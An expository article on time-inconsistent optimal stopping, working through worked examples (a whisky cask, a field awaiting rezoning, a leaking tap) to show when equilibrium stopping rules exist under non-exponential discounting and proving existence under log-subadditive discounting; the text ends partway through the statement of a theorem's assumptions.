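# Equilibrium stopping rules for time-inconsistent problems: when they exist and when they do not

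## Stopping problems, changing preferences and the game between selves

In a stopping problem, an agent watches a process change over time, may end it at any moment, and collects a payoff that depends on when it ends. Examples include deciding when to sell a share, start an investment project, leave a casino or give up smoking. The classical theory assumes that the plan an agent likes best today will still be the best one tomorrow, which fails when the agent's preferences shift as time passes. Economists then treat the agent as a succession of selves, one for each date or situation, who play a game with one another. They look for an equilibrium, which is a stopping rule that no single self would want to break. Some problems have no such rule, and whether one exists can depend on exactly how the agent discounts later payoffs.

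### Selling a cask

Suppose someone owns a cask of whisky that gains value with age. A buyer will pay 150 for it today, 200 in a year, 300 in two years or 400 in three, and after that the offer lapses. The prices are certain, and the owner's enjoyment of the money is proportional to the amount. When should the owner sell?

The *state* of the problem is whatever about the present matters for the decision, here the cask's age. The *payoff* f(x) is what the agent gets by stopping in state x, so f(0) = 150 and f(3) = 400. The *discount function* δ(t) is the weight that the agent gives today to a payoff t periods ahead, with δ(0) = 1. From state x, a plan to stop at time τ is worth

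J(x, τ) = E[δ(τ) f(X_τ)], starting from X₀ = x,

where X_t is the state at time t and E takes the average over chance. The cask involves no chance. A share price does, and there τ may depend on how the price has moved so far, though never on how it will move later.

A *stopping rule* specifies whether the agent stops or continues in each state and, if necessary, at each date. A *stationary* rule depends only on the current state, and the states where the agent stops form its *stopping region*, S. "Sell once the cask is two years old" is a stationary rule with S = {2, 3}. Much of the literature considers only stationary rules. The usual reason, given in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (Tan, Wei and Zhou, 2019), is that with an infinite horizon and laws of motion that never change, a self who finds the process in state x faces the same problem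 at any date, so the state alone identifies that self.

### A plan that goes stale

Let the owner's discount function be δ(1) = 0.6, δ(2) = 0.54 and δ(3) = 0.486. Discounting takes 40 per cent off the value for the first year of waiting and only 10 per cent off what remains for each further year. The table shows what each sale date is worth to the self who owns the cask at each age.

| Self at age | Sell at 0 | Sell at 1 | Sell at 2 | Sell at 3 |
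|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 120 | 162 | 194.4 |
| 1 | | 200 | 180 | 216 |
| 2 | | | 300 | 240 |

Today the owner's best plan is to wait three years. In two years, however, the owner will prefer 300 immediately to 400 a year later, which will then be worth only 240 to them. This change in preference is called *time inconsistency*, and it happens even though the owner has learned nothing new and prices are exactly as expected.

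Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, give the general definition of time consistency. They write τ*(x) for the best stopping time of an agent in state x. The problem is time-consistent if τ*(x) = t + τ*(X_t) whenever the agent reaches time t without having stopped, meaning that the old and new plans have the same stopping time. The cask problem fails this condition because τ*(0) = 3 but 2 + τ*(2) = 2. Discounting is only one source of such conflicts. Huang and colleagues mention a gambler who plans to leave the casino after winning 1,000 dollars but keeps playing because winning that much has changed the gambler's appetite for risk.

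Exponential discounting, δ(t) = e^(−rt), prevents this conflict. At date t, a payoff at date s has weight e^(−r(s−t)), which equals e^(rt) times e^(−rs). The factor e^(rt) is the same for every remaining plan, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and all selves rank those plans alike. An owner who discounts by 10 per cent every year wants to hold the cask for three years, and still wants to at ages one and two. An owner who discounts by 40 per cent every year sells at once, and would also sell at ages one and two. The conflict comes from combining the 40 per cent rate for the first year of delay with the 10 per cent rate for later years.

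Conversely, if the relative weight of two future dates never changes as they approach, then δ(s + t) must equal δ(s)δ(t) for all s and t, and the only decreasing discount functions that satisfy this are exponential. The result goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which calls exponential discounting the "harmony case" and gives the example of someone who makes the same division of consumption between 1957 and 1958 whether choosing in 1956 or in 1957. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) restates the result as a condition on the rate at which a consumer would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another.

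Strotz pointed out that discounting can turn a person against an earlier plan only if the weight given to a future date depends on its distance from the present. A man may value champagne next 26 September more highly because that is his birthday, but this weight is attached to the calendar date and does not change as the day approaches.

### The discount functions

Four families cover most of the examples in the literature.

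| Discount function | Formula | How impatience changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ(t) = e^(−rt), or a constant factor per period | Constant |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | δ(0) = 1, δ(t) = βρ^t for t = 1, 2, …, with β and ρ between 0 and 1 | One steep first step, constant afterwards |
| Generalised hyperbolic | δ(t) = 1/(1 + γt)^k, with γ, k > 0 | The discount rate is kγ/(1 + γt), which falls towards zero |
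| Two-rate mixture | δ(t) = λe^(−r₁t) + (1 − λ)e^(−r₂t), with 0 < λ < 1 | The rate starts at the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ and falls towards the lower one |

The cask's owner is quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 2/3 and ρ = 0.9. With k = 1, the generalised hyperbolic function becomes the plain hyperbolic one. The two-rate function is the simplest true *mixture of exponentials*, a weighted average of exponential discount functions. Tan and colleagues point out that such an average can describe a group whose members are each consistent but discount at different rates. Generalised hyperbolic discounting also belongs to this class, because when the weights on the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale γ, the average is exactly 1/(1 + γt)^k.

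The three non-exponential families all have *decreasing impatience*. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Huang and Zhou, 2018) illustrates this with two choices. Many people prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 in 100 days. A quasi-hyperbolic agent who counts time in days makes both choices whenever βρ < 10/11 < ρ. Formally, impatience decreases if, for every wait j ≥ 1, the ratio δ(i + j)/δ(i) rises with i, so the same extra wait reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion when it starts later.

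A weaker property is *log-subadditivity*:

δ(i)δ(j) ≤ δ(i + j) for all i and j.

In words, a wait of i + j periods, judged in one go, loses no more value than a wait of i periods followed by a wait of j that the agent judges afresh. (The name fits −ln δ, which is subadditive.) Decreasing impatience implies it in one line:

δ(i + j)/δ(i) ≥ δ(j)/δ(0) = δ(j), and multiplying by δ(i) gives the inequality.

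The reverse implication fails, since exponential discounting satisfies log-subadditivity with equality but has constant impatience. Huang and Zhou count quasi-hyperbolic discounting as a case of decreasing impatience, though it does not quite meet their strict definition, because the ratio for a one-period wait rises from βρ to ρ after the first period and then stays constant. Log-subadditivity still holds, since the one-line argument needs only a ratio that never falls below its starting value. In the cask example, δ(1)δ(1) = 0.36, which is less than δ(2) = 0.54.

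### Three agents and one cask

Strotz described three ways in which a person might respond to such a conflict, and later writers turned them into three types of agent.

The *naive* agent does not notice the problem. At every moment this agent works out the best plan under current preferences and stops only if that plan is to stop immediately. The naive owner keeps the cask at age zero, intending to sell at age three, and keeps it at age one with the same intention, since waiting is worth 216 and selling is worth 200. At age two, selling is worth 300 and waiting is worth 240, so the owner sells a year earlier than planned. Strotz called someone who behaves this way with money a "spendthrift". Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, describe a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow and who therefore never quits.

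The *precommitted* agent chooses once and binds later selves to that choice. This owner signs a binding contract today to deliver the cask in three years, and gets the full 194.4, valued today. Strotz saw many examples of precommitment, including insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, and said he took his own academic salary in twelve instalments even though taking it in nine would have earned him interest. He thought people would precommit more if the future were less uncertain, since a binding promise also gives up the freedom to adapt.

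The *sophisticated* agent foresees the conflict but cannot bind his future selves, so he looks for what Strotz called "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The sophisticated owner of the cask reasons backwards. At age two he will sell, because 300 beats 240. At age one, waiting would therefore mean a sale at age two, worth 180 to him then, so he will prefer the 200 on offer. Today, waiting would therefore mean a sale at age one, worth 120 to him now, so he sells the cask immediately for 150.

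By today's valuation, the precommitted owner ends up with 194.4, the naive owner with 162 and the sophisticated owner with 150. Foresight makes the sophisticated owner worse off here because today's self would like to wait two years but knows that next year's self will sell early, and so sells now. The sophisticated owner would pay up to 44.4 today for an enforceable contract to wait, which the naive owner sees no need for.

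The three agents behave identically when a problem is time-consistent, so there was no need to distinguish them in classical theory. When they differ, it is not obvious whose behaviour should be called "optimal". Huang and colleagues regard the theory of time-inconsistent problems as mainly a description of how each type acts, rather than advice on what is best to do.

### The equilibrium condition

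The sophisticated owner's reasoning leads to a general definition. Fix a stationary rule with stopping region S, and consider the self in state x, who takes it for granted that all later selves will follow the rule. This self has two options. Stopping yields f(x). Waiting hands the decision on, and the process then runs until it next enters the stopping region. Call that time T_S, the first t ≥ 1 at which X_t lies in S. Waiting is then worth J(x, T_S). In discrete time, S is an *equilibrium* if

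- f(x) ≥ J(x, T_S) for every state x in S, and
- f(x) < J(x, T_S) for every state x outside S.

Huang and Zhou's condition requires that stopping be at least as good as waiting for the next visit to the stopping region in each stopping state, and that waiting be strictly better in every other state. Because T_S starts counting at one, a self in a stopping state compares stopping now with waiting until the next visit, which may come in the next period or much later. Continuous time needs a more delicate definition because a single self controls no stretch of time.

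For the cask, the whole set {0, 1, 2, 3} passes. "Wait three years", with S = {3}, fails because the self at age two gains by selling. "Sell at two", with S = {2, 3}, fails because the self at age one values selling immediately at 200 and waiting at 180.

No other region passes either, and this is the general pattern for problems with a last date. The final self has no decision to make. The self before it compares two known numbers, and each earlier self does the same in turn. Each comparison has an answer, so an equilibrium exists, and it is unique once the agent has a fixed rule for ties. Huang and Zhou's agent stops when indifferent, while Jin and Yang's continues. This choice is only a convention on a finite horizon, but ties caused serious trouble early in the subject's history.

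### From Strotz to Peleg and Yaari

Strotz studied consumption rather than stopping. His consumer divides a fixed stock of consumption over continuous time and discounts later enjoyment by its distance from the present. For a consumer who plans consistently, he proposed replacing the true discount function with the exponential one that has the same slope at the present moment, then maximising as usual. In his derivation, each self controls a very short interval and can only rearrange consumption within it, while the amounts consumed before and after stay fixed. A self who could leave more or less to the future, and so change what later selves do, would face a harder problem.

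Robert Pollak took up that harder problem in 1968. According to Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Pollak considered Strotz's solution faulty, and Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Pollak divided time into periods and worked backwards from the last, as the owner of the cask does, and he suggested making the periods ever shorter to approach continuous time. Encarnacion found this procedure ingenious but cumbersome.

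Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari made the game explicit in 1973 by treating the decision-maker at each date as a separate player and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The survey *Who Are I* (2021) points out that Pollak's equilibrium must hold from every starting point, including situations the agent will never reach, while Peleg and Yaari's need hold only from the agent's actual starting point, which they thought was the better requirement. The stopping condition above follows Pollak in applying to every state.

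Peleg and Yaari also found that consistent plans can fail to exist. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a numerical version of their example. Four selves consume in turn, and each gives full weight to their own consumption and half weight to all later consumption. The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. The second self can consume 0.4, which secures one unit for each of the last two selves, or consume 1 and leave the third self a choice. The third self can then consume γ and leave the fourth nothing, or consume nothing so that the fourth gets 1.

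The third self values the fourth's unit at one half, so it takes γ if γ exceeds 0.5 and abstains if γ is smaller. It also abstains when γ is exactly 0.5, because consistent planning breaks ties in favour of the preceding self. If the third self will abstain, the second self consumes 1, which is worth 1.5, rather than 0.4, which is worth 1.4. If the third self will take γ, consuming 1 is worth 1 + γ/2, which is at most 1.4, and the second self consumes 0.4. The first self's total is therefore 2.2 − γ when γ is above 0.5 and 2 − γ otherwise. It wants the smallest γ greater than 0.5, but no such number exists, so it can get arbitrarily close to a total of 1.7 without reaching it.

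The difficulty comes entirely from the tie. If the third self had taken γ at exactly 0.5, the first self would have chosen 0.5 and received 1.7. But Gul and Pesendorfer show that, with at least four periods and a continuous range of consumption levels, no fixed rule for breaking ties based on past consumption ensures existence in every problem of this kind. Peleg and Yaari restored existence by letting a self's behaviour also depend on which decision problems earlier selves had faced. Gul and Pesendorfer object that behaviour then often jumps when the problem changes only slightly.

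Plans that depend on history only through the current state, such as stationary stopping rules, have the same weakness. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, note that such plans do not generally exist, but that they do exist in problems with a last date when production is uncertain.

### No optimal plan, or no equilibrium

A problem can have an equilibrium even if no plan is best for every self. When preferences are inconsistent, there is generally no such plan. The cask has none because the first two selves want to sell at age three, while the self at age two wants to sell at once. It still has a unique equilibrium. Time inconsistency means that no plan stays optimal, and economists introduced the concept of equilibrium to deal with this.

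The absence of an equilibrium is a more serious failure, because it leaves the sophisticated agent with no rule that all the selves would keep. In Peleg and Yaari's example, there is no equilibrium because one self has infinitely many options and none is best. A stopping problem with pure rules cannot fail for this reason, because each self has only two options, stop or continue, and one is always at least as good as the other. However, the self in some state may do better to continue if the rule is to stop there, and better to stop if the rule is to continue. If there is a last date, reasoning backward from it always avoids this problem. With an infinite horizon, there is no last self to reason back from, and there may be no stationary equilibrium rule even though every self has an optimal stopping time.

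## How an endless horizon can leave no equilibrium

### Working back from a last date

The owner of the cask found the equilibrium by reasoning back from the last offer, and the same procedure works for any problem with a last date T, on which the agent must stop. If chance is involved, each self makes the comparison separately in every state and averages over what waiting may bring. Jin and Yang write this as a recursion. If τ_{t+1} is the stopping time that results from waiting at date t, then

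τ_t = t if stopping now is worth more to the self at t than τ_{t+1} is, and τ_t = τ_{t+1} otherwise.

Each self values τ_{t+1} by its own preferences, so the discount function can have any shape. With a last date, the equilibrium is unique apart from ties. Each convention for breaking ties gives exactly one equilibrium, and every equilibrium comes from one of these conventions. In *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, Nutz and Zhang (2019) show the same uniqueness for a different inconsistency, where a firm cares only about outcomes in which it has not gone bankrupt before it stops.

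The resulting rule generally depends on the date as well as the state, because a self with one year left may act differently from a self with two. It must also cover dates that the agent will never reach. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) gives the example (N, Y, N, Y) for a task that someone must finish within four periods, where Y means doing the task and N means waiting. This person does the task in period 2, but the entries for periods 3 and 4 still matter because they determine what would happen if the period-2 self waited.

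Huang and Zhou describe a second way to reach the same rule. It starts from any rule, lets every self switch to its best reply to that rule, and repeats. Whatever the starting rule, the selves at T − 1 act correctly after one round and those at T − 2 after two, and after T rounds the rule stops changing. An equilibrium is a rule that this procedure leaves unchanged. With no last date, the rule may keep changing forever.

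### A field that may become building land

Suppose a farmer can sell a field for 1. Each year, the council rezones it for housing with probability 0.1, which permanently raises its price to 5. The farmer earns no income from the field while she waits, and she can wait as long as she likes. There are two states, low before rezoning and high after it. In the low state, she faces the same price and the same chance of rezoning every year.

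If δ(1) = 0.9, she sells in the high state regardless of what her later selves would do, because waiting can bring at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That leaves two stationary pure rules to consider, one in which she also sells in the low state and one in which she waits there for rezoning.

Take exponential discounting first, with δ(n) = 0.9ⁿ. If every low-state self waits, the field sells in year k with probability 0.9^(k−1) × 0.1, and waiting is worth

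5 × 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.9³ + …) = 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.37.

This is more than 1, so waiting for the high state is an equilibrium. If next year's self will sell in either state, waiting one year brings 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. The average is 1.4, which is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 today. This is more than the 1 from selling now, so selling in the low state is not an equilibrium.

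Now keep the field, the prices and the odds, and change only the discount function, to δ(1) = 0.9, δ(2) = 0.3, δ(3) = 0.05 and almost nothing after that. The farmer still gives next year nearly full weight, but she cares much less about the year after. If next year's self will sell, waiting is worth 1.26 as before, since only δ(1) enters. If no low-state self will ever sell, waiting is worth

5 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.081 × 0.05 + …) ≈ 0.61.

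| Discount function | Waiting, if next year's self sells | Waiting, if no low-state self ever sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, … | 1.26 | 2.37 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.05, then almost nothing | 1.26 | 0.61 |

With the second function, both stationary rules fail. If the rule is to sell, each low-state self prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 1.26 and selling is worth 1. If the rule is to wait, each prefers to sell, because waiting is then worth only 0.61. Huang and Zhou's corrections therefore keep alternating between "sell" and "wait". This result does not depend on the tiny weights beyond the third year. Even if the discount function stayed at 0.05 from then on, waiting for the high state would be worth only about 0.79, still less than 1.

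Every low-state self has the same optimal plan, which is to hold the field for exactly one more year and then sell at whatever price it fetches. A naive farmer intends every year to sell next year, and never sells until the council acts. A sophisticated farmer sees that she can't count on next year's self to sell. She can't settle on selling now either, because if she were sure her later selves would sell, she would rather wait and let them.

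### Huang and Zhou's example

Huang and Zhou make this point with an example that has the same structure and simpler numbers. It has two states, 1 and 2, and stopping in state x gives a reward of x. From state 1, the process stays or moves to state 2 with probability 1/2 each, and once in state 2 it never leaves. They set δ(1) = 3/4 and leave the later weights unspecified.

Stopping in state 2 pays 2 and waiting there at most 2 × 3/4 = 3/2, so any equilibrium stops in state 2. If it also stops in state 1, a self there who waits gets

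(3/4) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 9/8,

which is more than 1, so that self would wait. If the equilibrium does not stop in state 1, waiting is worth

The sum 2 × Σ (½)^k δ(k) over k = 1, 2, 3, … equals 3/4 + 2 × Σ (½)^k δ(k), where the second sum starts from k = 2.

When the later weights fall fast enough, this is below 1 and the self in state 1 would stop, so no region is an equilibrium. A δ(2) of at most 1/4 is enough, because the remaining sum then adds less than another 1/4.

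In both examples the discount function violates log-subadditivity. For the field, δ(1)δ(1) = 0.81 but δ(2) = 0.3, so the farmer's impatience increases with distance in time. Huang and Zhou know of only one serious study of such discounting and mention the criticism that it lacks empirical relevance. They also suggest that log-subadditivity can be seen as necessary for the whole game-theoretic approach, but their example does not support so strong a claim. If δ(2) is 1/2 in their example, log-subadditivity still fails, because δ(1)δ(1) = 9/16 is greater than 1/2. But waiting in state 1 is worth 3/4 + 1/4 plus a positive remainder, which is more than 1, and stopping only in state 2 is an equilibrium.

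### What happens to backward induction

If the farmer must sell by a fixed last date, we can find her choices under the second discount function by working backwards. With one year left, waiting in the low state is worth 1.26, so she waits. With two years left, she knows that next year's self will wait in the low state. Rezoning next year contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. Otherwise, with probability 0.9, she sells on the last date for an average of 1.4, which contributes 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.38. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.83, so she sells. With three years left, next year's self will sell, so waiting is again worth 1.26 and she waits.

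| Years left | Value of waiting in the low state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.83 | Sell |
| 3 | 1.26 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.83 | Sell |

Each finite version has exactly one equilibrium, with no ties. But the farmer's first decision is to wait if the number of years is odd and to sell if it is even, so it keeps alternating as the deadline is extended. With exponential discounting, she waits whatever the deadline, and also when there is none. The value of waiting rises from 1.26 with one year left to 1.47 with two and 1.64 with three, and approaches 2.37 as the number of years grows.

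The alternating pattern is an equilibrium of the endless problem if the rule may depend on the date. Suppose the farmer sells the low-priced field in even years and holds it in odd years. If she waits in an even year, she will not sell at the low price until two years later, so waiting is worth 0.83 and she sells. In an odd year, next year's self will sell, so waiting is worth 1.26 and she waits. Selling in odd years and holding in even years works equally well. No other pure rule is an equilibrium, because a self facing the low price wants to wait if next year's self will sell at that price and to sell otherwise, so each year's decision must be the opposite of the next.

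In Huang and Zhou's example, too, letting the rule depend on the date can restore an equilibrium. If δ(2) is below 1/3, stopping in state 1 on alternate dates is an equilibrium. Nutz and Zhang cite the example as a case where discounting can leave no equilibrium, but that holds only under Huang and Zhou's definition, which requires rules to be stationary.

The even-year rule is the limit of the finite equilibria with an even number of years, and the odd-year rule is the limit of those with an odd number. Nutz and Zhang use a general version of this idea to prove existence in their problem. Because only two actions are possible at each date and in each state, one can pick out infinitely many ever longer horizons whose equilibria agree on the first action, then infinitely many of those whose equilibria also agree on the second, and so on. The actions on which they agree make up a rule for the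 endless problem. Under mild conditions, the values of waiting converge too and the rule is an equilibrium, though the argument does not guarantee that it is stationary.

Their paper has an example with no stationary equilibrium. The firm discounts exponentially, at 0.999 per period, and the inconsistency comes only from its disregard of outcomes after bankruptcy. The process moves back and forth between two states, A and B, until it goes bankrupt or reaches a state where stopping is the obvious choice. The numbers are chosen so that a self in B wants to do whatever the next self would do in A, while a self in A wants to do the opposite of what the next self would do in B. If the self in A stops at some date, the self in B one date earlier also stops, the self in A two dates earlier waits, the self in B three dates earlier waits, and the self in A four dates earlier stops again. There are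 exactly two equilibria, and both repeat every four dates. The example shows that stationary rules can fail even when discounting is exponential, though the margins are small. Stopping in B is worth 2, while waiting there is worth 1.997 if the next self would stop and just over 2 if not.

In all these cases, the result depends on how a self responds to the next one. When selves want to copy their successors, an endless horizon adds equilibria. In another of Nutz and Zhang's examples, a firm starts in state 1 and each period goes bankrupt, stays put or moves to state 2, with probability one third each. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and stopping pays 1 in state 1 and 1.2 in state 2, values within the range they allow. Waiting in state 1 is then worth 0.99 if the next self stops there and 1.03 if no later self does, so "stop everywhere" and "stop only in state 2" are both equilibria. If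 there is a last date, however distant, only "stop everywhere" is an equilibrium, and it is the worse of the two for a self in state 1.

### Selling by lottery

Date-dependent rules are awkward because nothing about the field distinguishes even years from odd ones, and a farmer who lost count would not know what to do. A *randomised* rule avoids this by giving every low-state self the same probability p of selling.

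Two quantities determine what waiting is worth under such a rule. In each later year in which she still has the field at the low price, rezoning followed by a sale contributes 0.1 × 5 and a sale at the low price contributes 0.9 × p. The chance that neither happens and the field carries over to another year is q = 0.9(1 − p). Waiting is therefore worth

W(p) = (0.5 + 0.9p)(0.9 + 0.3q + 0.05q² + …).

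W is 0.61 at p = 0 and 1.26 at p = 1, as before. It rises continuously between these values, so it equals 1 at exactly one point, p ≈ 0.51. If later selves sell with that probability, the present self is indifferent between selling and waiting, so it gains nothing by departing from the rule.

Pure stationary rules failed because there are only two of them, and W is above 1 under one and below 1 under the other. Randomising lets W take the values in between, including 1. In continuous time, randomising means choosing a rate of stopping, which needs more care.

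The lottery is worse for some selves than the alternating rule. Each low-state self must be indifferent between selling and waiting, so each gets exactly 1, the price of selling at once. Under the alternating rule, selves in selling years also get 1, but those in waiting years get 1.26. Indifference also means that no self has a reason to choose 0.51 over any other probability. The lottery is an equilibrium only because other probabilities would break the indifference of earlier selves.

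### A repair that can always wait until tomorrow

The field example relied on an unusual discount function, but the standard model of procrastination produces the same difficulty with ordinary quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a tap leaks and its owner has no deadline for repairing it. The repair takes effort that costs 1, and each day of delay costs 0.12 in wasted water, incurred that day. The owner gives today's costs full weight and all future costs half weight, with no further discounting.

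Repairing the tap today costs 1. If the repair happens d days from now, today's self counts today's water in full and the rest at half weight:

0.12 + ½ × [0.12 × (d − 1) + 1] = 0.56 + 0.06d.

Repairing the tap tomorrow costs 0.62, so waiting one day is always preferable to repairing it now. Waiting seven days costs 0.98, which is still slightly better than repairing it now, but waiting eight days costs 1.04, which is worse. Never repairing it has an infinite cost.

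The state is the same every day (the tap leaks), so the only stationary pure rules are "repair it now" and "never repair it". The first is not an equilibrium because each self would leave the job to tomorrow's self, at a cost of 0.62. The second is not an equilibrium because each self would rather do the job than let the tap leak forever.

Rules that depend on the date can be equilibria. Suppose the owner plans to repair the tap on every eighth day if it is still broken. On a repair day, waiting would delay the repair by eight days, so that day's self does the job. On any other day, the next repair day is one to seven days away, so that day's self waits. There are eight such rules, one for each possible first repair day, and no other spacing works. With a shorter cycle, the selves on repair days would put the job off, and with a longer one, some self in between would prefer to do it early.

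O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, found this structure in a slightly different model, where finishing a task brings benefits every period from the next one on. Each person has a longest tolerable delay, d*, and a sophisticated person's plan must schedule the task every d* + 1 periods. In their model, a day's delay loses a benefit that would have arrived the following day, so today's self gives half weight to the first day's loss as well. With the tap's numbers, the cost of a delay of d days becomes 0.5 + 0.06d, so the tolerable delay rises to eight days and the cycle to nine.

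A deadline picks out one of the cycles. If the owner must repair the tap by day T, he will repair it on day T if it still leaks then, and the same holds for days T − 8, T − 16 and so on, back to the first week or so. Moving the deadline by one day moves the repair by one day, unless the shift starts a new cycle. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person will tolerate a delay of two periods, and lengthening the horizon from 1,007 periods to 1,008 delays the task by one period. The many equilibria of the endless problem are the limits of the unique equilibria of longer and longer finite problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that these equilibria do not come from selves rewarding or punishing one another.

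There is a stationary randomised equilibrium as well. If each later self repairs the tap with probability p, the expected number of days of delay from tomorrow on is (1 − p)/p. Today's self is indifferent when

1 = 0.12 + ½ × [1 + 0.12 × (1 − p)/p],

which gives p = 3/22, or about 0.14. The owner then waits a little over six days on average. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention a rule of this type in a footnote but exclude it from their analysis, because long finite horizons do not generally produce it. They conjecture, without proof, that it is the only mixed equilibrium of its kind.

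If the owner gives future costs full weight, a delay of d days costs 1 + 0.12d, so he repairs the tap at once. Immediate repair is then the only equilibrium, with or without a deadline, so the bias towards the present removes the stationary rule. With the bias, the owner's discount function is log-subadditive, since ½ × ½ is less than ½. But the general existence theorem for such functions does not cover the tap, because it requires payoffs that are not negative and here stopping brings only a cost.

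The equilibrium cycles also depend on very accurate foresight. If an owner thinks his later selves will give future costs a weight of 0.52, but the true weight is 0.5, he never repairs the tap. He thinks those selves would tolerate a delay of six days but not seven, so he expects one of them to do the job within seven days of today. He will tolerate a seven-day delay himself, so he leaves the job to them, and every later self does the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that for any naivety, however slight, there are tasks a person would put off forever even though doing them now is better than never doing them. In their model, a fully sophisticated person delays for at most one cycle.

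Foresight helps here, whereas it made the owner of the cask sell at once for 150. The difference is whether the cost or the reward of stopping comes first. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, naive people put off activities with immediate costs and do those with immediate rewards too soon. Sophistication reduces the delay but makes people act even sooner when the reward is immediate.

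### An offer that improves for ever

In the field and tap examples, each self has a best plan, and the difficulty is fitting those plans together. An endless horizon can leave no equilibrium even for an agent whose preferences never change. Suppose a buyer offers n/(n + 1) on day n, so the offer is 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, and so on. The seller does not discount, and gets nothing if the sale never happens.

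The offers approach 1 but never reach it. Selling on any given day is worse than selling the day after, and never selling is worst, so the seller has no optimal plan. There is no equilibrium either, even with the earlier remedies of letting the rule depend on the date and randomise. If there were one, the self on day n + 1 could secure (n + 1)/(n + 2) by selling, so reaching that day would have to be worth at least that much to him. The self on day n values outcomes the same way, so he would also value waiting at (n + 1)/(n + 2) or more, which exceeds the n/(n + 1) he could get by selling. He would therefore wait with certainty. The same holds on every day, so the seller would never sell and waiting would be worth nothing, which contradicts the lower bound on its value.

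Nutz and Zhang note a similar failure for a firm that is certain to go bankrupt eventually and whose reward for stopping keeps rising. Every self prefers to wait, but a firm that always waits never reaches an outcome it values.

*Approximate equilibrium* is a natural fallback. The seller could refuse every offer before day 99 and accept any offer from then on. A self who departs from this rule on day 99 gains about 0.0001 by waiting for the next offer, and later selves could gain even less. In *Doing it now, later, or never*, Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues (2016) study a class of games in which an endless line of players decide in turn whether to end the game or pass it on. They show that, for any positive margin, these games have a rule from which no player can gain more than that margin by departing. Exact equilibria in pure strategies exist if payoffs are *upper semicontinuous*, meaning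 that when a series of plans converges to a limiting plan, the limiting plan is worth at least as much as the value the series approaches.

The ever-improving offer fails this test because selling later and later is worth almost 1, while the limiting plan, never selling, is worth 0. The farmer's problem passes the test. Her high-state selves always sell, so the problem reduces to a game of this kind among her low-state selves. The weight on distant years vanishes, so a very late sale at the low price is worth hardly more than no sale. The exact pure equilibria are the two alternating rules.

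Not every game with an infinite sequence of players has an approximate equilibrium. Cingiz (2018), in *Games and contests*, describes a game in which each player moves once and chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 1 and a risky one with a payoff of 2 if only a minority choose it and 0 otherwise. For small enough margins, this game has no approximate equilibrium that holds from every point onwards. It differs from a stopping problem, where one player can end the game by stopping, because no single player's choice affects the outcome.

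## Why decreasing impatience and positive rewards guarantee an equilibrium

The farmer had no stationary equilibrium under her second discount function because waiting one year was better than selling at the low price, but waiting for the high price was worse. This cannot happen with log-subadditive discounting and nonnegative payoffs, because a wait of n years then loses no more value than n separate waits of one year. So if it is worth waiting one year, it is also worth waiting for the high price.

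### The calculation for two states

Let the field sell for a in the low state and b in the high state, and let p be the yearly chance of moving from low to high. The farmer always sells in the high state. In the low state, her choice depends on two numbers:

- A = δ(1)[pb + (1 − p)a], the value of waiting if next year's self will sell at either price;
- W = b[pδ(1) + p(1 − p)δ(2) + p(1 − p)²δ(3) + …], the value of waiting if no low-state self ever sells.

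Selling in both states is an equilibrium if A ≤ a, and waiting for the high price is one if W > a. Both rules fail only if A > a and W ≤ a.

Now suppose the discount function is log-subadditive and write d for δ(1). Then δ(2) ≥ d², δ(3) ≥ δ(2)δ(1) ≥ d³, and so on, so δ(n) ≥ dⁿ for every n. The proof takes three lines:

1. If A > a, then dpb > a[1 − (1 − p)d].
2. Dividing by the bracket gives dpb/[1 − (1 − p)d] > a.
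3. Because δ(n) ≥ dⁿ, W ≥ pbd[1 + (1 − p)d + (1 − p)²d² + …] = dpb/[1 − (1 − p)d] > a.

So whenever selling fails as an equilibrium, waiting succeeds. With exponential discounting, δ(n) equals dⁿ, and A > a and W > a become the same condition. Exactly one of the two rules is then an equilibrium. Other discount functions can separate the two conditions, in either direction:

| | W > a | W ≤ a |
|---|---|---|
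| A ≤ a | Both rules are equilibria | Only selling is |
| A > a | Only waiting is | Neither is |

The farmer's second discount function, with A = 1.26, W = 0.61 and a = 1, belongs in the bottom right cell. No case falls in that cell when the discount function is log-subadditive.

### The general theorem

Huang and Zhou prove the corresponding result for any number of states, in discrete time and with no last date. They assume that

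- the state follows a Markov process with fixed laws of motion, so that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state;
- the payoff f is bounded and never negative;
- the discount function falls strictly from δ(0) = 1 towards zero, so that never stopping is worth nothing;
- δ(i)δ(j) ≤ δ(i + j) for all i and j.

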